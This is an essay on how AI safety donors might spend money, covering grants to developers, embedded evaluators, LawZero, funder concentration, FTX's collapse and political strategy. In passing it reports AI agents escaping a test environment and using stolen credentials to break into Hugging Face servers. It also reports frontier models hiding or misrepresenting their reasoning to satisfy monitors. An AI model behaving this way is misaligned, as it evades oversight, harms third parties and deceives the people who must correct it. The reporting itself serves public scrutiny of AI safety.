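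Even a grant restricted to safety research can end up funding a developer's other work, because the developer can cut its own safety spending in response. Suppose a developer plans to spend $400 million of its own money on safety research, and a donor gives it another $50 million for the same purpose. If the developer then cuts its own contribution by $40 million, safety research gains $10 million and the rest of the company gains $40 million. The company is likely to spend some of that $40 million on training more capable models. The donor could insist that the company keep spending at least $400 million of its own money, but she would need to see its accounts to enforce this, and a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter has little reason to agree for $50 million.

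A safety funder might still buy something that a developer would not pay for itself, such as letting outsiders reproduce its safety experiments and publish whatever they find, though the company's willingness would matter more than the funder's money. An investor who wants the leverage Tallinn had in 2021 would have to find a developer that is still small and accept the risk of creating another competitor in the AI race.

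Anyone can still buy the shares to earn money for later grants, but a donor who buys at a $1.5 trillion valuation cannot expect the returns of someone who bought in 2021. Mission hedging requires only that the shares do better when AI advances quickly, which might still be true. A fund holding many AI companies and chip makers would provide the same hedge without betting on one developer.

### Relying on safety researchers inside companies

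Developers now employ many of the researchers whom safety funders might otherwise support, so the late-2026 disputes inside these companies show how far outsiders can rely on them. The most public dispute followed a security failure. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in August.

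At the start of October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI later called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

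The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

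Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. A company that gives outside evaluators access needs rules about confidential information, and a well-meaning employee can break them. But OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the investigation and decided the punishment. The researchers also feared that how the company described the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

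Even a modest chilling effect could matter. If five employees know about a serious problem and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of raising it with someone outside, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will. If seeing colleagues dismissed cuts each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 41 per cent. Members of a large safety team share an employer, and therefore a reason to keep quiet, which matters to a funder who counts on them to warn the public.

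*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, including employees who spoke anonymously. The sources told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is solvable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

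OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The delay is the sort of decision safety funders hoped a careful developer would make. But the report relies on anonymous sources and does not establish what share of employees have these doubts, so it cannot show whether the companies usually heed their safety teams.

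Supporters of work inside companies can point out that these employees saw the danger before anyone else could. Critics can answer that outsiders learned about it from a news report. Both are reasons to fund people who can see what happens inside a developer but do not depend on it for their jobs.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Both companies began admitting such people in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

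OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. All four study how AI models behave or how they work internally. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models in training, in tests or in use at the company try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what it could and could not examine. This matters because readers might otherwise take a report that found no problems as evidence that there were none, when the evaluators had not seen the relevant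 records. Transluce's team has only six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the training process.

Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that it breaks Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also credits the company with choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

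These programmes give safety funders some access to developers without ownership. A grant to an evaluator provides some of what Open Philanthropy wanted from its board seat, people inside who ask about safety, without helping a developer train larger models. The same evaluator can also work at several developers, as METR does. But evaluators have no vote, and they stay only as long as the company lets them. They will be more useful if funders pay them enough to refuse bad terms, and if governments eventually make access compulsory.

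### LawZero and the Alignment Project

Funders can also support research that doesn't need a developer's permission. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, started the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build Scientist AI, a system that answers questions but pursues no goals. LawZero began with about $30 million, which paid for all of its early work. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the same amount, but that added about 3 per cent to the pledges OpenAI already had.

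LawZero concentrates on one research approach, which has different weaknesses from the methods developers favour. It has no product to rush out, so a grant should add little to the race unless others use its research to build more capable systems. But $30 million is less than four hours of Anthropic's spending. LawZero still has to show that a system without goals is useful enough for people to choose, or that it works as a guardrail on the kind of model developers already sell. Showing either would require experiments on large models, which is the strongest reason to give LawZero more money.

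The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took the opposite course with its Alignment Project. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million and offers computing power and grants of up to £1 million. It invites researchers from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science who may never have worked on AI safety. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries, which works out to at most £450,000 each on average. The project diversifies across research approaches, but a single institution chooses among them.

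Most of the work funded by the sixty grants is too recent to judge. Many of the projects are theoretical or use small models, so moderate grants suit them. Their methods will eventually have to work on frontier models, and the institute's relationships with developers might help researchers test them there.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic is also a backer, so the project is not wholly independent of the companies. This matters less than it would for an evaluator, because a mathematician studying how to verify an AI system's answers does not judge a particular company. It could matter if the project came to depend on developers for most of its money and began to avoid research that might lead to expensive rules.

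The donor could not sensibly give $1 billion to either LawZero or the Alignment Project, because each would reach diminishing returns long before spending it. That sum is more than 30 times what LawZero started with and more than 25 times the Alignment Project's budget in February 2026. With tens of millions of dollars, however, she could double either organisation's budget, while the same gift to Anthropic would cover at most a day of its costs. To make adoption more likely, she could also fund trials on large models and pay evaluators to report whether developers use the methods that work.

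Funders who choose these alternatives may still be relying on the same people's judgement. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had each backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and both were among the first donors to LawZero, the organisation meant to offer an alternative.

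## One large grantmaker or several

The staff of Coefficient Giving now make much of that judgement. In August 2026 they committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports annual totals of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion or more for 2026.

### How much the field depends on Coefficient Giving

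The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, lists eleven funders. Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of their total giving in 2025. Its share falls to about 56 per cent in the digest's projections for 2026, which include $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Several of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another.

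Economists who study monopolies measure concentration by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. This gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For these eleven funders, that number rises from about 1.8 in 2025 to about 2.7 in 2026.

Around the end of 2024, a common estimate was that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main source of money, often supplied 80 per cent of a grantee's budget. The newer figures cover the whole field rather than individual grantees, so a typical grantee may still be as dependent as before. Coefficient's share of funding also depends on what counts as AI safety. By its own broad estimate of the field in 2024, its $168 million in grants made up 22 to 37 per cent of the total, though that sum may leave out some of its policy grants.

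### Why Coefficient wants other funders

As an example of its own blind spots, Coefficient Giving said in its 2025 appeal for new donors that it had been slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of that research. Coefficient also said that policy groups need donors who suit their audience. For example, a conservative group is more persuasive with conservative money, and a group working on European law benefits from European donors.

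Many of its best grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source. An outside donor's dollar can therefore unlock about one more dollar from Good Ventures, which helps to explain the claim that outsiders can find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If a dollar to such a grantee does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the outside dollar does v units of good. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a grant worth 1 unit to one worth v. The donor's total effect is

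v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1.

When v is 1, the match adds nothing, because Good Ventures would have done as much good elsewhere. An outside dollar is worth 2 of Good Ventures' marginal dollars when v is 1.5, and 5 when v is 3, so the estimate could be right even if the grantees are only 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. But Coefficient published the estimate in October 2025, and its AI safety budget has nearly tripled since. The advantage will also shrink as other donors arrive, because grantees with plenty of outside money don't need the match.

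### Two grantmakers or one twice the size

Some philanthropic advisers argue that two organisations the size of Coefficient would do more good than one twice as large. These advisers run firms or funds that would gain if donors spread their money, but the argument still deserves an answer.

They point out that one programme officer's decision can determine whether a small group survives, and that some grantees plan their work around what Coefficient will think of it. On this view, the number of funders in a field matters less than whether another could take over a grantee's budget if the main one left. Around the end of 2024, for instance, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be conscious. It may have been right each time, but few funders who disagreed were large enough to replace its grants.

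Coefficient has since moved decisions closer to individual grantmakers. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. This lets Coefficient move fast. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. But if the two people deciding on a large grant share a blind spot, that can determine the outcome.

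The advisers also doubted that a large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient has already done so in AI safety, where its giving grew by 109 per cent in 2025 and will probably grow by more than 180 per cent in 2026. It says that staff time is the main limit on further growth. An organisation short of staff can spend faster by making larger grants, and Coefficient recently approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Rapid growth at one grantmaker may therefore also concentrate money on fewer recipients.

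The first argument against a second Coefficient is the same shortage of staff. By one count in late 2025, only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. A new organisation that hired twenty of them would add no capacity, and it would add little independence if they kept their old views. Two funders may also pay for the same budget twice, or each wait for the other to commit first.

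A new grantmaker will probably make worse decisions at the start. If its grants do 20 per cent less good per dollar than Coefficient's, giving it $500 million does as much good as giving Coefficient $400 million. The donor has to believe that a second opinion is worth the $100 million difference, or that the newcomer will improve quickly.

Coefficient can provide some variety by itself. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while others hedge across a wider range of dates. It is also drawing on more donors, though not necessarily on more people's judgement. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger expects other organisations to have plenty of room. According to Pollard, he told a public discussion in July 2026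 that he did not foresee an "overwhelmingly dominant role" for Coefficient.

### When one enthusiastic funder is enough

Having several independent funders can make harmful projects more likely to go ahead. In 1859 many Australian landowners could have released wild rabbits, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, to think that a few would do little harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to describe a problem that arises even when everyone means well. Each person's estimate of a project's value contains some error, and the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody.

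If five funders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent.

The same independence lets other funders support good projects that one funder would have missed. Suppose each funder approves 60 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of harmful ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for funding a project | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
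|---|---|---|
| One funder decides | 60% | 10% |
| Either of two funders is enough | 84% | 19% |
| Any one of five is enough | 99% | 41% |
| At least two of five must approve | 91% | 8% |
| At least three of five must approve | 68% | 0.9% |

Leaving aside the cost of the grants, whether to add another funder who can act alone depends on how much damage harmful projects do. If one proposal in ten is harmful, a second funder is worth adding if a harmful project does no more than 24 times as much damage as a good one does good. A fifth funder is worth adding only if a harmful project does less than about twice as much. This favors a handful of grantmakers over dozens.

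Five funders who require a second approval fund more of the good projects and fewer of the harmful ones than a single funder does. They would lose much of this advantage if they all relied on the same advisers, since the second approval would then add little information.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest similar remedies. Funders can share their reasons before deciding, hold a vote, or raise their own standards to allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic. In one version of the model, four people who cannot communicate should each act only if a project looks better than neutral by at least the standard deviation of their errors. Giving each funder a veto causes the opposite problem, because it blocks good projects. If a project needed money from all five funders in the table, only 8 per cent of good projects would go ahead.

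Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks may have done more good than harm in the past, though people may remember the successful ones better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on that concession. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) takes a middle position. A chemist can safely let a doubtful drug candidate through because later trials exist to catch side effects, but Armstrong thought future AI would combine extreme risks with weak regulation, so fewer mistakes would be caught in time.

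Most safety grants, such as one for a theory of how models learn, would do little harm beyond the wasted money if they failed. A second approval is worth the delay for the few grants that could do lasting damage, such as research that might reveal how to make a model more dangerous.

### What happened when FTX collapsed

The FTX Future Fund made the field less reliant on Open Philanthropy in 2022, although people often cite it as a warning against relying on one funder. The fund opened that February with money from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million across all its causes, Fortune (2022) reported.

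FTX went bankrupt in November. The Future Fund's staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and announced that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, but gave no total. The loss to AI safety was smaller than headlines implied. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing the New York Times, reports that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million was the investment in Anthropic, and about $30 million was Future Fund money earmarked for AI safety.

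The disruption went beyond the $30 million. Some people had left other jobs because they expected the fund to support them. Groups that had already received their grants feared the bankruptcy court would take the money back. The news organisation ProPublica, which had a grant from a related foundation, learned that its payments for April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold.

Open Philanthropy became the backstop, though not immediately. It honoured its existing commitments but paused most new grants in its programmes on catastrophic risks while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it told many applicants to expect to wait about a month. It also considered whether a fall in the price of Meta shares, the source of most of Good Ventures' money, was another reason to raise its standards. The two largest funders had therefore become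 poorer in the same year, for partly separate reasons.

Open Philanthropy then invited applications from grantees who had never received their FTX money, and from some who had received it but wanted to set it aside to return. It spent $753,162 helping individuals change careers and supported some organisations through separate grants. Grantees whose work fell outside its interests had to seek funding elsewhere.

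If each funder has an independent 5 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year, a field with two funders has a 0.25 per cent chance of losing both and a 9.75 per cent chance of losing at least one. Compared with having a single funder, a total loss is far less likely, but the chance that some grantees lose a funder nearly doubles. A group that gets all its money from one funder is no safer unless the other is willing to step in. Grantees can protect themselves better by taking money from both and keeping a year's costs in reserve.

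### Many donors with shares in one company

Grantees of the new donors at Anthropic should face less risk of having to return money than FTX's grantees did. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) notes that Anthropic sells a real product for real revenue, so nobody should have to return donations of honestly earned shares if the price later falls. The amount available to donate could still shrink quickly.

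On 19 November, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching shares were worth $156 billion. Canelakes (2026) calculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the same shares were worth about $144 billion four days later. That drop of about $12 billion is at least 16 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024, although most of the money may go to other causes. Many employees' shares are still locked up, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of theirs, so they can't yet protect the value of their gifts by selling.

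A field's income is hardly more stable with hundreds of donors who hold the same shares than with one donor. If changes in their wealth have a correlation of 0.8, twenty equally rich donors provide about as much stability as 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for AI judges with similar errors.

Existing funders have ties to the same companies. Anthropic's early investors Moskovitz, Tallinn, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic), together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for six of the eleven funders in the digest and about four-fifths of its expected giving for 2026. A much smaller fraction of the money depends on AI shares, since most of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. But if AI shares crashed, few large funders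 would be both unaffected and able to make up the shortfall.

As the case for mission hedging implies, a crash would matter less if it happened because AI progress had stalled. But if investors sold Anthropic's shares because a less careful rival had overtaken it, donors would have less money just when they needed more.

The donors may also think alike. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose* argues that Anthropic's employees could end up funding similar things without planning to, because they share colleagues, information, advisers and a financial interest in the company. It acknowledges that their views vary and that drug company employees do give to critics of their industry. Government funding for AI safety is also growing. Once the donations start, someone could easily check the prediction by comparing how much these donors and other safety donors give to groups that want AI development to stop.

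Pledging shares to charity does not remove the conflict of interest. A donor who will keep nothing still has more to give away if the company does well, and may believe that its success is good for the world. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, will probably get little of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that, because funders reject most proposals for ordinary reasons. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

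Grantees can still criticise a funder they depend on. Commenting on the Future Fund's resignation statement, someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that MIRI had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder, and didn't think this had hurt its chances of further grants. Good Ventures later stopped funding MIRI, though not necessarily because of the criticism.

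Some groups protect their independence by turning money down. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This leaves it with fewer possible donors. A wealthy person with no AI shares could therefore do an unusual amount of good by funding evaluators and critics, even if she knows less about the field than Anthropic's employees.

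### One political strategy or several

Political spending on AI safety is more concentrated than research funding. American private foundations cannot pay for election campaigns, so the money comes from companies and individuals. Only a few organisations are ready to spend it. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to one of them, Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards.

Leicht argued in *The Flood* (July 2026) that the safety movement had overcommitted to a single strategy. He says the main groups block early compromises in Congress because they expect their position to improve with time. They do this in alliance with labour unions, child safety groups and populists, many of whom would never accept a narrow deal on AI safety.

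Leicht's main example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have applied the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI nationwide and strengthened the federal centre that tests models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but thinks it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that other politicians who care about safety will now be afraid to propose compromises.

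He also argues that concentrated money attracts opposition. In a Democratic primary in New York, safety donors spent about $19 million supporting Alex Bores, while a group funded by the AI industry spent heavily against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start. One race cannot show whether the money was wasted, because the spending also made Bores better known and may have discouraged the industry from attacking other candidates.

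Leicht would rather fund groups that can each speak to a different part of either party than concentrate on one alliance. The case for concentration, as he describes it, is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and no Democrat can win a majority against unions and child safety groups, so donors should back the one alliance that could pass a law. He replies that once a group has found a message that works and a few politicians to carry it, extra money does little and mostly pays for expensive contests that public opinion will decide.

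Under Leicht's proposal, two safety groups might spend their donors' money on opposite sides of the same bill. This risk is smaller in research, where two laboratories can test rival theories without getting in each other's way. Leicht accepts the risk because he thinks nobody yet knows which policy is best, but such a conflict would do serious harm if Congress had only one good chance to pass a law. Donors who share his view also have little time. Many of Anthropic's employees will be free to give in spring 2027, and a new group needs experienced staff and a reputation in Washington before it can use large sums well.
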